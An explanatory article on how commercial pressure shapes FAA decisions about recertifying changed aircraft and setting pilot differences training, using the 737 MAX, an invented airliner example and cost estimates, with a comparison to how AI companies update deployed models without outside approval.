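# Commercial pressure to avoid pilot retraining and recertification, and its counterpart in AI model updates

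## How a changed aircraft, its pilots and a changed AI model are approved

Commercial pressure to avoid retraining and recertification arises when a company changes a product whose safety has already been checked. Airliners are the best-documented case. Manufacturers keep a successful design in production for decades and change it many times, with new engines, a longer fuselage or different cockpit screens. After each change, someone must decide whether the manufacturer has to prove the aircraft safe again under current standards (recertification) and whether pilots of the older version need new training (retraining). Both cost money, so manufacturers and airlines benefit when the regulator classes a change as small.

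Who decides that a change is big enough to need new proof or new teaching, and who pays? In United States civil aviation the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides, working largely from evidence that the manufacturer produces at its own expense, and the airlines then pay for most of the teaching. Companies that sell AI models also change their products after release, but they generally decide for themselves which changes need fresh tests and what to tell users. (AI engineers use "retraining" for adjusting a model on new data. Here the word always means the retraining of people, and "further training" covers the models.)

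### The type certificate and the rules behind it

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that each aeroplane also needs its own airworthiness certificate before anyone may fly it. Under the federal regulation, which the website CustomsMobile reprints as *Type certificate*, a type certificate includes the operating limitations, a data sheet and the list of rules against which the FAA recorded compliance, as well as the drawings.

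That list is the certification basis. Airworthiness rules change, and under the federal code (eCFR) a new design must normally meet the versions in force on the day the maker applies. The maker submits the design, test reports and calculations, and certifies that it has complied. The FAA must then find that the aircraft meets the rules and that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. If a design falls short of a rule, the FAA can accept other features that give an equivalent level of safety. If a feature is so novel that no rule adequately covers it, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft. An application for a large airliner is valid for five years. A maker that takes longer must reapply or move its application date forward, which can make newer rules apply.

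The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a "minor" change to a certified design as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA can approve minor changes by an agreed method before it sees any data. All other changes are "major", and the maker must show that the change and the areas it affects comply. If the FAA finds a change so extensive that it would need a substantially complete investigation, the maker must apply for a new type certificate.

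For most new versions of existing airliners, makers apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. The FAA's *Amended Type Certificate* says this certificate approves both the modification and how it affects the original design. An aircraft approved this way is called a derivative. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and it received its own amended certificate half a century later. The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines how much of a derivative may continue to meet older rules.

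"Appreciable", "so extensive" and "substantially complete" have no numerical definition, so the FAA has to judge whether a change meets these thresholds. It does so for a change that the maker has designed and described. A maker that knows where the line probably is can design to stay under it. This is not improper, and it can be good engineering, since a proven design has years of service behind it. But it means that the commercial interest is present from the start of the design, long before any regulator sees an application.

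### Two decisions, made by different people

Before an American airline can fly a new airliner, the FAA must decide whether the aircraft meets the airworthiness standards and how much training its pilots need at a minimum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing describes this arrangement in a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true. Entirely different groups made the two decisions, with different personnel and reporting lines.

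The Aircraft Certification Service is responsible for airworthiness. It develops the safety standards and issues initial and amended type certificates, according to the National Academies' *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*. The Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), which the FAA now calls the Aircraft Evaluation Division, is responsible for pilot training. Its staff are operations inspectors, airworthiness inspectors and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures.

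Under the FAA's current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), staff from its Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) work directly with the certification engineers, review flight manuals and take part in some of the flight testing. But the two groups are separate and need different information, and a manufacturer may deal with them through different people. On the 737 MAX, Boeing had one team supplying information to the AEG and another supplying the certification staff, so a fact could reach one side of the FAA and not the other, as happened with MCAS, the aircraft's automatic nose-down software.

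### Type ratings and the five levels of training

To captain a jet or any large aeroplane, a pilot needs a type rating, a permanent entry on the pilot's licence for that aircraft type. Whether a new version needs a new rating depends on how much a pilot must learn to switch from the old one. The FAA grades this differences training from Level A to Level E. Versions under one type certificate share a type rating as long as the training stays at Level D or below. Level E generally means a separate rating, although new equipment such as a head-up display can require Level E training without one. Similar aircraft under separate certificates can also have ratings that count as "common", and the industry often uses "common type rating" for these as well as for shared ratings.

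| Level | How the pilot learns | The kind of difference it suits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads a bulletin or revised manual pages alone | An updated version of a familiar engine |
| B | Watches a presentation, attends a lecture or works through a computer tutorial | A new audio system that works much like the old one |
| C | Practises on interactive software, a cockpit procedures trainer or a simple training device | Tuning the radios through a new kind of control unit |
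| D | Flies manoeuvres in real time on an advanced training device or a lower-grade full flight simulator | A speedbrake that now has variable positions |
| E | Trains in a high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Large differences in handling |

The examples are the FAA's own or follow its sample tables closely. The FAA says a Level A difference should not reduce safety even if the pilot never reads the bulletin or forgets it. At Level B the pilot has to understand the difference, so someone must present it properly. Level C adds hands-on skill with a single system. At Level D the pilot has to use several skills at once while the simulated aircraft keeps moving. The checks that follow training have their own A-to-E scale, so a version might be marked C/B, meaning Level C training with a Level B check.

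Simulators have their own letter grades, from A to D, which are separate from the training levels. A Level D simulator is the highest grade and is used for Level E training. The FAA's current minimum for Level D training is typically a Level 6 flight training device, a cockpit replica that need not move. The Department of Justice, writing about the 737 MAX, described Level D training as generally including full flight simulator sessions. Both can be true, because an airline may always use better equipment than the minimum, and the dispute over the MAX was about simulators.

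Training becomes expensive for an airline somewhere between Level B and Level D. A pilot can finish a Level B course on a tablet in hours, anywhere in the world. The Department of Justice noted that Level D requires the pilot to travel to the airline's simulator. A simulator costs millions of dollars, and pilots can't fly passengers while they train in one.

### How a training level is set

The FAA publishes its decision on training in a Flight Standardization Board (FSB) report. The board is a panel of FAA staff, and the AEG's management appoints its chair. The manufacturer starts the process by choosing a "base" aircraft for comparison, listing how the new "candidate" differs from it, and proposing a training level. It also proposes the tests and supplies the aircraft or simulators and a safety pilot. The board and the manufacturer agree in advance on what will count as a pass.

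If the maker wants Level A or B, the board usually runs an equivalence test called T1. The test uses pilots who are current on the base aircraft and have had no instruction in the new one. They fly a check in the base aircraft to set a baseline, then a check in the new aircraft. If they fly the new aircraft to the agreed standard, reading or a computer lesson is enough training.

A maker that expects its pilots to need more training can go straight to T2, a comparison of handling in which pilots fly selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in both aircraft, again without being trained first. Failing T2 leads to Level E and a separate type rating. If the aircraft passes, T3 follows, in which pilots take the maker's proposed course, are checked, and then fly as an airline crew would, with weather, air traffic control and perhaps some equipment out of service. The FAA includes this last part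 because a check samples a pilot's skill only in a narrow and highly structured setting.

The board can decide by analysis, without a flight, when a change does not affect handling and needs no more than Level B. Typical cases are a higher maximum weight, a conversion from passengers to cargo, a minor avionics upgrade, or an engine change that needs no significant redesign of the flight controls. The board can also compare handling by analysis if it is satisfied that handling has not changed significantly.

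The board then accepts the manufacturer's proposal or sets stricter terms, circulates a draft report to the manufacturer, airlines and pilots' associations, and publishes the final version. FAA inspectors use the report to approve each airline's course. A manufacturer that fails at one level can usually revise its course and try again at that level or a higher one, but it can try a lower level only with something new, such as a redesigned aircraft or a better training device.

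This procedure guards fairly well against optimism, because the FAA selects the test pilots, who fly the new aircraft without training on it, and evaluates the results. Its weak point is the list of differences, which the manufacturer first draws up. A system that the manufacturer omits or describes wrongly may never be tested. The FAA's guidance also encourages manufacturers to design aircraft with common characteristics and counts the training efficiencies among the safety benefits, so its policy often agrees with an airline's wish for less training.

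### How an AI model reaches its users

The behaviour of an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, its weights. The developer trains the model by adjusting the weights until it predicts enormous quantities of text well, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Before release, the developer tests the model for ability and for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers to test for and when. The developer reports the test results in a system card, sometimes called a model card, and then releases the model in its own app, through a programming interface on which other businesses build products, or both.

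Development continues after an AI model is released. A model update is any change to a deployed model's weights, system prompt or serving software that can alter its behaviour. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation, and the serving software runs the model on the company's machines. Changing the weights takes further training, whereas an employee can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and the company can send it to every user the same day. The engineering effort behind an update is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change.

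Businesses that use a model through a programming interface can often choose between a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, and an alias, which is a name that the AI company can point to a newer version. An alias spares the customer the work of switching, but the model can then change while the customer's software stays the same. A snapshot avoids that until the company retires it, though changes to the software that runs the model can still affect its behavior. People who use a chat app usually have less control and get whichever version the company is serving. Aviation has nothing quite like an alias, because a manufacturer cannot alter an aircraft type's approved design without going through one of the approval routes for changes.

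Companies generally need no licence or outside approval to release or update a general-purpose model, and this was still true in the United States and the European Union in late 2026. Laws in both places require large developers to assess and disclose risks, but not to wait for a regulator's consent. China is the main exception, since companies there must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. A model inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, is also subject to that product's rules.

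The company that updates an AI model usually decides whether the change is large enough to need new tests and a new system card. It pays for those tests and loses time to competitors while they run. Nobody has the job, as the AEG does for aircraft, of giving the new version without instruction to people who are used to the old one and seeing how they get on. Customers who depend on a model do some of that work themselves by rerunning their own checks after an update, if they know about it.

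## From the 1960s to 2003: old approvals carried over to new versions

The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968 as a short airliner with two slim engines close under a low wing. In the 1980s Boeing fitted much wider engines. To keep them clear of the runway, it had to mount them ahead of the wing and flatten the bottom of the intakes. In the 1990s it gave the aircraft a larger wing and new cockpit screens, and by 2001 the longest version was almost 50% longer than the first. Boeing amended the 1967 certificate each time. Douglas did much the same with the DC-9, whose last descendant, a Boeing 717, left the factory in 2006.

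One such change tends to lead to another. An airline wants more seats, so the maker inserts an extra section of fuselage. This makes the aircraft heavier, so it may need more thrust. At each step the maker can reuse its tooling and much of its test evidence. Developing a wholly new airliner had meanwhile become very expensive, and the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) gives that expense as one reason makers increasingly chose to change old designs.

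### Why new versions could keep old rules

Until the early 1940s, an American manufacturer that put a different engine on an approved aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then in force. This was a small burden because the standards barely changed from year to year. Then technology began to change faster, and so did the standards, so a manufacturer making an extensive change might have to meet rules quite unlike those it had first met. The FAA's predecessor relieved manufacturers of this burden by requiring a new certificate only for very extensive changes.

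For everything else, under the version of 14 CFR 21.101 that applied until the changed product rule, the maker could choose whether a derivative would meet the rules listed in its existing certificate or those in force on the day of the application. The industry calls the first option "grandfathering". The FAA had no authority to require a later rule simply because it would make the aircraft safer. When a new feature was too novel for the old rules to cover, the FAA could set requirements for it, but could require only the level of safety those rules provided. A derivative that kept its 1960s certification basis was therefore held to a 1960s level of safety, even for equipment the rules had not anticipated.

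The FAA still applied some new standards to aircraft already in production or in service, and manufacturers adopted other improvements voluntarily. In 2000 the FAA said that the long-running designs were not unsafe and had features that met the intent of most current standards, although manufacturers did not have to prove this.

### Criticism and a new rule

The FAA worried mainly that small changes would add up. Each version differed little from the one before, but after several rounds a maker could be selling a considerably different aircraft that it had never had to check against all the recent standards. Critics in the United States and abroad also complained that changed aircraft had an unfair commercial advantage over new designs, which had to meet the later rules.

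In 1989 the FAA joined a task force of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots from North America and Europe. A successor group sent it a draft rule in 1994, and the FAA published its proposal on 2 May 1997. More than half of the 90-odd comments came from people who owned or modified aircraft other than airliners and feared that the cost would stop anyone from improving old aeroplanes. The FAA gave light aircraft an easier procedure. Fairchild, a manufacturer, thought the real problem was trade, not safety, which the FAA denied. The British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, thought the proposal too weak because any part of an aircraft that a change did not touch could keep meeting superseded rules indefinitely. Another commenter suggested reviewing such parts every ten years. The FAA rejected that, and also rejected recertifying every product every ten years.

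The FAA published the final rule in the Federal Register on 7 June 2000, and it took effect the same day, but airliner makers did not have to comply until 10 December 2001. Less than a month before that deadline, a second notice with the same title, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2001), postponed compliance to 10 June 2003 for all aircraft, engines and propellers. Manufacturers doubted that different FAA offices and foreign regulators would draw the line between "significant" and "not significant" changes in the same place. The FAA used the extra time to work on its guidance. One revision, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2003), is dated 28 April 2003, six weeks before the new deadline.

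The most important change was that a maker now starts from current rules and must justify each older one it wants to keep. Before, it started from its old rules, and the FAA had to show that they were inadequate. A 2012 amendment narrowed what the maker must show to be compliant from the "changed product" to "the change and areas affected by the change". According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), this only brought the wording into line with what the agency had always intended and practised.

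### The rule as a series of decisions

The current text of the rule is in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. The FAA's advisory circular AC 21.101-1B, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), explains how to apply it. The circular is not binding, but a maker that uses its method must follow the whole method. The maker proposes an answer at each stage, and the FAA makes the final decision.

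The maker first names the exact version it is changing and lists the changes in broad terms, such as "thrust increase" or "fuselage plug". It must also count earlier changes of the same kind if they did not update the set of rules that the aircraft has to meet. If a maker asks for 5 per cent more weight after earlier increases of 4 and 3 per cent, the FAA treats the request as an increase of about 12 per cent.

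The next question is whether the change is *substantial*, meaning so extensive that the maker needs a new type certificate. The FAA considers it substantial when most of the evidence behind the old approval no longer applies. Its examples for airliners are: a different number of engines, a wing moved from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, an all-metal aircraft redesigned in composites, or a subsonic aircraft made supersonic. Putting new engines in roughly the old positions is a much smaller change.

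If the change is not substantial, the maker can agree to meet current rules and skip the rest of the classification. If the maker chooses not to, it sorts its changes into groups. Changes go in the same group if one requires another, as a longer fuselage requires extra thrust to lift it. A cockpit modernisation done at the same time may form its own group. The FAA judges the significance of each group separately.

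A group is *significant* if it meets any one of three tests:

- The aircraft no longer has the same general configuration.
- The principles of construction have changed, for instance from metal to composite in the main structure.
- The assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

The circular has long tables of examples. For airliners, increasing thrust or design weight by more than 10 per cent is significant, and so is lengthening the cabin, but replacing one integrated avionics system with another is not. Some entries are open to interpretation. For example, whether installing an autopilot is significant depends on whether it brings new ways to fail.

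If a group of changes is not significant, the maker may keep its existing certification basis. If it is significant, the maker must identify every area the change affects, including areas it does not physically touch. A longer fuselage, for example, alters how the aircraft handles and how quickly passengers can get out. The affected areas must meet current rules unless the maker can show that doing so would not materially improve safety or would be impractical, while the rest of the aircraft stays under the old rules.

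The FAA finishes by checking that the resulting set of rules is adequate, even for changes that are not significant. For example, if a maker adds a flight-critical electronic display to an aircraft whose old rules did not cover lightning, the FAA will require the modern lightning rules.

### What "impractical" means

Under the changed product rule, compliance counts as impractical when its cost is out of proportion to the safety it would add. The manufacturer may count redesign, tooling, lost seats or range, and operating costs, which in the circular include training. It may not cite its own small size or the cost of redrawing documents. In 2014 the FAA accepted an argument of this kind for the 737 MAX's crew-alerting system.

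The circular gives two worked examples of how the balance can come out. In one, a manufacturer is lengthening an airliner and wants to keep its old fuel-tank access covers, although a later rule requires covers that resist fire and flying debris. There had been two relevant accidents in 200 million departures, or about one every 27 years for a fleet of 2,000 aircraft each flying five times a day. Better covers would cost little, so the FAA requires them.

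The other maker is converting passenger aircraft into freighters. A later rule would require the structure to survive a sudden hole of 5.74 square feet in the fuselage. The original design could survive a hole of 1.1 square feet, and the converted one could survive 3.65 at the front and 2.65 at the back. There had been four relevant accidents in 200 million departures, or about one every 34 years for this fleet, flying twice a day. The expected accident rates in the two examples are therefore close. But the FAA accepts the older rule for the freighter because full compliance would require major changes to the floor beams and the maker had already strengthened the structure part of the way toward the later standard.

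This is a defensible way to spend money on safety. But the outcome depends on cost estimates that the maker is best placed to produce, and the FAA says clear criteria are hard to specify.

### One aircraft, classified twice

The Heron is an invented airliner. The FAA certified it in 1988 and approved a version with 5 per cent more take-off weight in 1999 under the same rules. In 2017 the maker applies to build a version with new engines, another 4 per cent more take-off weight and 8 per cent more thrust. The new engines are more efficient because they push more air around the core, so their casings (nacelles) are wider, and the maker mounts them slightly higher and further forward. This changes how the aircraft handles in steep climbs. To make it feel like the old one, engineers program the existing flight-control computer to adjust the tail automatically.

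On a generous reading, neither group of changes is significant, so the 1988 rules apply throughout. Weight has risen by about 9 per cent in all and thrust by 8, both under the 10 per cent line. The FAA's table treats an alternate engine in the same position as not significant if thrust rises by less than 10 per cent, and it disregards a "small" increase in nacelle diameter. The maker calls its increase small and presents the software as a separate, modest addition to a computer already on board. The FAA's final check could still apply a later rule to the software, but only if someone at the FAA recognises it as something the 1988 rules did not foresee.

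On a strict reading, the whole group of changes is significant. The wider nacelles come from a higher bypass ratio, which the FAA's table lists as significant because it affects performance and flying qualities across the whole aircraft. The engines have also moved, and the software belongs in the same group because it would have no purpose without them.

| Area | Generous reading | Strict reading |
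|---|---|---|
| Engine mountings and nearby wing structure | 1988 rules | 2017 rules |
| Handling and stall behaviour | 1988 rules | 2017 rules |
| New flight-control function | 1988 rules, unless the FAA finds them inadequate | 2017 rules |
| Cockpit warnings for the new engines and software | 1988 rules | 2017 rules, unless the maker shows that they are impractical or add no material safety |
| Passenger doors, untouched by the change | 1988 rules | 1988 rules |
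| Rules that the FAA has made retroactive | Apply | Apply |

Even under the strict reading, the maker has one more argument. The FAA exempts "secondary changes" from current rules. The maker would not have made these changes for their own sake, and they only restore what the aircraft could already do. A maker might describe the Heron's software this way. But a change does not qualify if it creates a need to alter the flight manual, so a function can lose the exemption if pilots need to read about it. The FAA adds that if the classification is not straightforward, the change is not secondary, and a careful reviewer would probably refuse the claim here. Still, a maker with such a function has a reason to prefer that the manual not mention it.

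The Heron's software is the hardest part to classify, and the FAA's tables for airliners offer only rough comparisons, such as autopilots and fly-by-wire controls. In its final report, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), an advisory body drawn mostly from industry, said the guidance did not account for how far makers would integrate formerly independent systems. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposes new definitions.

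### What it costs to call a feature new

On the strict reading, the Heron's maker must test and analyse the affected areas against nearly thirty years of additional rules. It must list each rule, the version it proposes to meet and the reason for any older version, and then settle disagreements with the FAA in formal papers. If this work runs past the five-year limit on the application and the change is significant, the maker must move to a later set of rules or justify each exception again. If the change is not significant, it can normally keep the old set.

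If a maker voluntarily meets a current rule, that rule becomes the starting point for later related changes in the same area. The count of cumulative increases then restarts, but the maker can never go back to the older rule there.

Companies acted as though the classification was worth money. While the FAA was drafting the rule, Raytheon, then an aircraft manufacturer, asked the agency to audit its regional offices so that lenient decisions would not give any region or manufacturer an economic advantage. European manufacturers complained that few changes were really significant and that justifying every exception would be burdensome. These comments are not evidence that any manufacturer misdescribed a change.

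Before adopting the rule, the FAA tried to measure the burden it would impose. It took a random sample of recent applications to change aircraft, engines and propellers, and judged how 227 of them would have fared. About 49 per cent would have counted as not significant, and a further 10 per cent would have been excused from later rules because applying them was impractical or added nothing material. The other 41 per cent would have had to meet later rules, but in most of those cases compliance costs would have risen by less than a tenth. Only 1.3 per cent of the sample faced an increase of more than a quarter. But the sample covered every kind of modification, and the FAA based its totals on an assumed project cost of $100,000. Developing a re-engined airliner costs billions, so the figures are a poor guide to the cases where the pressure is greatest.

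### The case for keeping old rules

A design that airlines have flown for decades has evidence behind it that a new design lacks. The FAA argued in 2000 that it "makes little sense" to force changes on a well-understood design with a good record merely to satisfy a newer standard. The agency also warned that applying later rules to areas unaffected by a change might make an aircraft less safe, because redesigning parts that work can cause unforeseen development problems.

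The cost of compliance also affects safety. If a maker drops an improved version because full compliance is too expensive, airlines keep flying the old one without the improvements. One commenter predicted that the rule would stop makers from improving existing designs. The FAA disagreed, and its main answer was the exceptions for impractical and immaterial requirements. Without them, the rule would probably have kept some worthwhile improvements off the market.

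The rarer a danger is, the less a good record proves. Suppose a fault causes one accident in every 100 million departures, the rate in the FAA's fuel-tank example. A fleet with that fault would have about a 60 per cent chance of making 50 million departures without such an accident, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the fault is absent. In the 1990s, a commenter raised a related problem. If a later version of an aircraft already meets a new rule, its good record can make the older version look safe too. The FAA replied that it would count only the record of the version without the newer protection.

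The FAA also excludes service experience that isn't relevant to the new standard, which limits the argument most for an aircraft like the Heron. Thirty years of flights are good evidence about its doors and fuselage but much weaker evidence about how it handles with different engines, and a flight-control function that earlier versions lacked has no service record.

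## From the 1980s to 2011: why airlines pay for aircraft that fly alike

Manufacturers save money by keeping an old certification basis. They can also use a familiar cockpit to sell aircraft, because airlines save money when their pilots stay in a cockpit they know. Boeing and Airbus both began designing for cockpit familiarity in the early 1980s, in different ways.

### One rating for two Boeings

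Boeing developed the single-aisle 757 and the twin-aisle 767 together and gave them almost the same cockpit, though each has its own type certificate. *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy* (1981) set out a plan under which a pilot qualified on one would also be qualified on the other. More than 80 per cent of the replaceable units in the flight management system, which handles navigation and performance calculations, had the same part number in matching versions of the two aircraft.

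The FAA gave the 757 and 767 a common type rating. When Boeing added a longer model, the 767-400ER, it announced that existing 757 and 767 pilots could fly it "with minimal instruction" (Boeing, 2000). By then, more than 26 airlines operated both types. Boeing's selling points to them were freedom in assigning crews, similar manuals and a smaller stock of spare parts.

The FAA graded the same aircraft more strictly. *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007) uses the 767-400 as an example of Level D differences, because its new displays and switch positions meant that pilots of earlier 767s had to practise whole tasks in a training device. The hydraulic systems of the 757-200 and 767-200, by contrast, differed only at Level B. So a shared rating did not guarantee cheap training, and airlines had to check the difference level to know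 their costs.

### Short courses between Airbuses

When Airbus decided in 1983 to launch the A320, a short-haul jet, it already planned to follow it with the larger A330 and A340, and it chose to make all three fly alike. In these fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus programmed the computers so that a small twin-engined jet and a large four-engined one would respond in much the same way. It also gave the aircraft similar cockpits, colour codes and procedures.

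Airbus called the resulting short conversion courses cross-crew qualification (CCQ), a name that dates from the first evaluation, between the A320 and A340, in 1991. A pilot who completes one gains a new type rating, whereas 757 pilots could fly the 767 on their existing rating. IATA, the airlines' trade association, said in a white paper illustrated with Airbus's own slides that Airbus's conversion and differences courses take 40 to 90 per cent less time than a full type-rating course. Afterwards the pilot might need as few as four supervised flights. One commercial course, BAA Training's *CCQ Training*, takes eight days, with 24 hours of computer lessons and 12 hours of simulator training and testing, which is still far more than a Level B lesson.

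### Training levels become part of aircraft approval

Before 1991, the FAA's procedure for setting pilot training varied with the manufacturer, the project and the airline. Meanwhile, airlines were merging, leasing aircraft that differed from their own and choosing from a growing list of cockpit options. On 13 May 1991 the FAA issued Advisory Circular 120-53, which set out graded differences levels and standard tests. According to *Improvements to Structure and Format of AC 120–53B, Change 1* (2021), a paper from ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, the process focused particularly on pilots who often fly related aircraft in the same job.

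Manufacturers usually made their training proposals when they applied for certification. They now knew which tests they would face and what result each training level required, so they could design for a particular level years before the FAA evaluated the aircraft and tell airlines which level they were aiming for.

The FAA openly favoured this in its 2007 draft revision, citing the success of Boeing's common rating and Airbus's CCQ and writing that such credits could reduce unnecessary training costs. Under the draft, applicants would document the differences between two aircraft, instead of concentrating on what they had in common. A new test, T6, would also let landings in one type count towards the recent experience that a pilot needs in another. American airline pilots need three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, which can be hard to get on long-haul routes. In T6,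 pilots take refresher training in the aircraft they know, then make at least three take-offs and landings by hand in the other one, without any training in it.

The FAA issued the revision in October 2008 as *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations*. In November 2013 it replaced that document with another of the same title, which was in force when the board evaluated the 737 MAX.

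European regulators use the same levels and nearly the same tests, but they give two aircraft a single licence entry whenever the differences stay at Level D or below, regardless of the aircraft's type certificates. They too included the Airbus courses in their formal approvals. EASA's *Operational Suitability Data (OSD) for the Airbus A320* (2015) gave official status to a 2004 evaluation of conversion and mixed-fleet flying across the A320, A330 and A340.

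### Flying two versions on the same day

In mixed-fleet flying, a pilot flies two or more aircraft types, or versions of one type, in the same period of work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave the example of a pilot who flies a 737 NG (Next Generation, the version before the MAX) and then a 737 MAX later the same day.

The rules allow a pilot to fly two very different aircraft. IATA pointed out that a pilot who keeps up the training, checks and recent landings for both may fly a small turboprop one day and a Boeing 747 the next. Few airlines did anything like this on a large scale before the mid-1990s, because they worried about safety and would have had to pay for at least twice as many courses and checks. Credits for similar aircraft let a pilot alternate the checks between types and count landings in one towards those required in the other.

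The benefit depended on the airline. In the mid-1990s, Learmount and Phelan reported in *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?* that Cathay Pacific had 55 complete crews qualified on both the A330 and the A340 and was starting to see the gains. Lufthansa had dropped a similar plan for its A320 and A340 pilots because each fleet was already so large that sharing pilots would not make rosters more flexible.

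### What a training level costs an airline

| Cost | Level B | Level D |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | None | Buy more, or rent time on someone else's |
| Instructors | None for a computer lesson | One for each session |
| Pilots' time | A few hours, often at home | A day or more away from flying |
| Travel | None | Flights and hotels near the simulator |
| Reserve crews | One group covers both versions | Separate groups until enough pilots have trained |
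| Mixed-fleet flying | Available almost at once | Only for pilots who have finished the simulator course |

The first four costs occur once, except for any refresher training. The last two continue as long as some pilots can fly only one version.

Airlines keep reserve crews on call to replace people who are ill or stranded. Suppose a base needs 100 crews a day, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unavailable. If every crew can fly every aircraft, 11 reserve crews are enough on at least 99 days in 100. If 20 crews fly only the new version and 80 fly only the old one, the base needs 4 reserves for the first group and 9 for the second, so the airline pays for two more reserve crews every day. These extra reserves become a smaller share of all crews as both groups grow, which fits Lufthansa's decision.

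### An airline with 10,000 pilots

In January 2020 Southwest Airlines had nearly 10,000 pilots and three 737 MAX simulators, with three more expected that year. American Airlines had one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which collected these figures, counted 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world.

An imaginary airline of about Southwest's size shows what that shortage means. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

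- The 10,000 pilots form 5,000 crews of one captain and one first officer, who always train together.
- Level B is a two-hour computer lesson, which is the FAA's estimate for the MAX. The airline gives everyone a month to finish it.
- Level D is the same lesson plus one three-hour session in a full flight simulator. Three hours is the length that a Boeing pilot mentioned in an email while arguing that an airline did not need such a session. Nobody has to repeat it.
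- Each simulator runs six sessions a day, every day, and the airline uses it for nothing else.
- A session takes each pilot off normal duty for two days, including travel. It takes one instructor five hours, including the briefings.

The 5,000 three-hour sessions take 15,000 simulator hours. Three simulators can run a total of 18 sessions a day, so the airline needs 278 days to complete them.

| | Level B | Level D, three simulators | Level D, six simulators |
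|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator hours | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Instructor hours | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Pilot-days off normal duty | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Time to train everyone | 1 month | 9 months | 4½ months |

These are best cases. If routine training fills half of the sessions, nine months becomes eighteen. If the airline cannot pair captains with first officers and must give each pilot a separate session, the time doubles again. On the same assumptions, American, with one simulator and 2,100 crews, would need about a year of continuous use, or two years if routine training filled half of the sessions. The House committee's staff thought training all these pilots could take years, which is reasonable if the airlines also need the simulators for other work.

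The direct cost of the extra training is probably small for each aircraft. If a pilot-day costs $1,500, a simulator hour $500 and an instructor hour $200, all round guesses, Level D adds $42.5 million. Spread over the nearly 400 MAX aircraft that Southwest planned to have by 2026, that is a little over $100,000 each. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he considered the cost of the training differences minor, which is probably right for the direct cost alone.

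The airline also does not have to wait nine months to start flying the MAX. Southwest had 34 of them when regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. At 12 pilots per aircraft, the imaginary airline would need 408 pilots for a fleet that size and could train them in less than two weeks. But that small group could then fly both versions, while most of its pilots could fly only one. A MAX could not replace a broken-down NG unless its crew came from the small group, and every late schedule change would have to account for which pilots could fly which version. Airlines put a high value on avoiding this. In 2011 Southwest got Boeing to promise it $1 million per MAX if its pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably, roughly ten times the direct cost in this example.

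### Does flying alike make flying safer?

Manufacturers say that commonality is a safety feature. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, described to the House committee's staff a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two look, feel and handle alike, the pilot does not have to keep remembering which one it is. The FAA wrote similarly in 2007 that common handling and cockpit designs improve safety, and pointed to the record of the 757 and 767. Boeing had argued in the mid-1990s that no evidence linked any serious accident to pilots moving between types, but this was weak support because most airlines then kept each pilot on one type. Learmount and Phelan noted that the traditional preference for one type at a time also lacked in-depth human-factors research.

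Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of old learning on a new task. Transfer is positive when a habit from one aircraft is also right in another, and negative when the habit produces a mistake. Which kind occurs depends on whether the situation seems familiar to the pilot and whether the familiar action is still correct.

| | The usual action is still right | The usual action is now wrong |
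|---|---|---|
| **The situation seems the same** | The habit helps, and the pilot needs little training | The habit misleads, and nothing warns the pilot |
| **The situation seems different** | The pilot hesitates, then does the right thing | The pilot expects a difference and looks for the new procedure |

Making two aircraft more alike moves most situations into the top row. This helps when the correct actions are also the same, but when one of them has changed, the similarity makes a mistake more likely. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations warned in the 1990s that subtle changes can confuse pilots most. By then, British Airways had split its shared 757/767 technical manual in two because the systems had become too different for one book, but it kept a common flying manual.

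Hans-Ulrich Raulf of the German pilots' association, who helped develop the European licensing rules, thought it was dangerous to concentrate on similarities between aircraft. He compared a 747 that has lost some hydraulic power with a 777 whose fly-by-wire system has dropped to a simpler mode. Their cockpits might seem much alike in normal flight, but after these failures the two aircraft are radically different to fly. This matters most where software creates the similarity, because a failure can remove it just when the pilot is busiest.

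Time away from an aircraft also matters. Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens, whose research appears in PRISM Solutions' *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), described the worst case as a pilot who flies only one type for six months and then has to fly another without refresher training. They thought these conditions could easily lead to negative transfer. Mixed-fleet flying partly protects against this, because a pilot who alternates often stays in practice on both aircraft. It helps less with emergency procedures, which the pilot may not use for years on either one.

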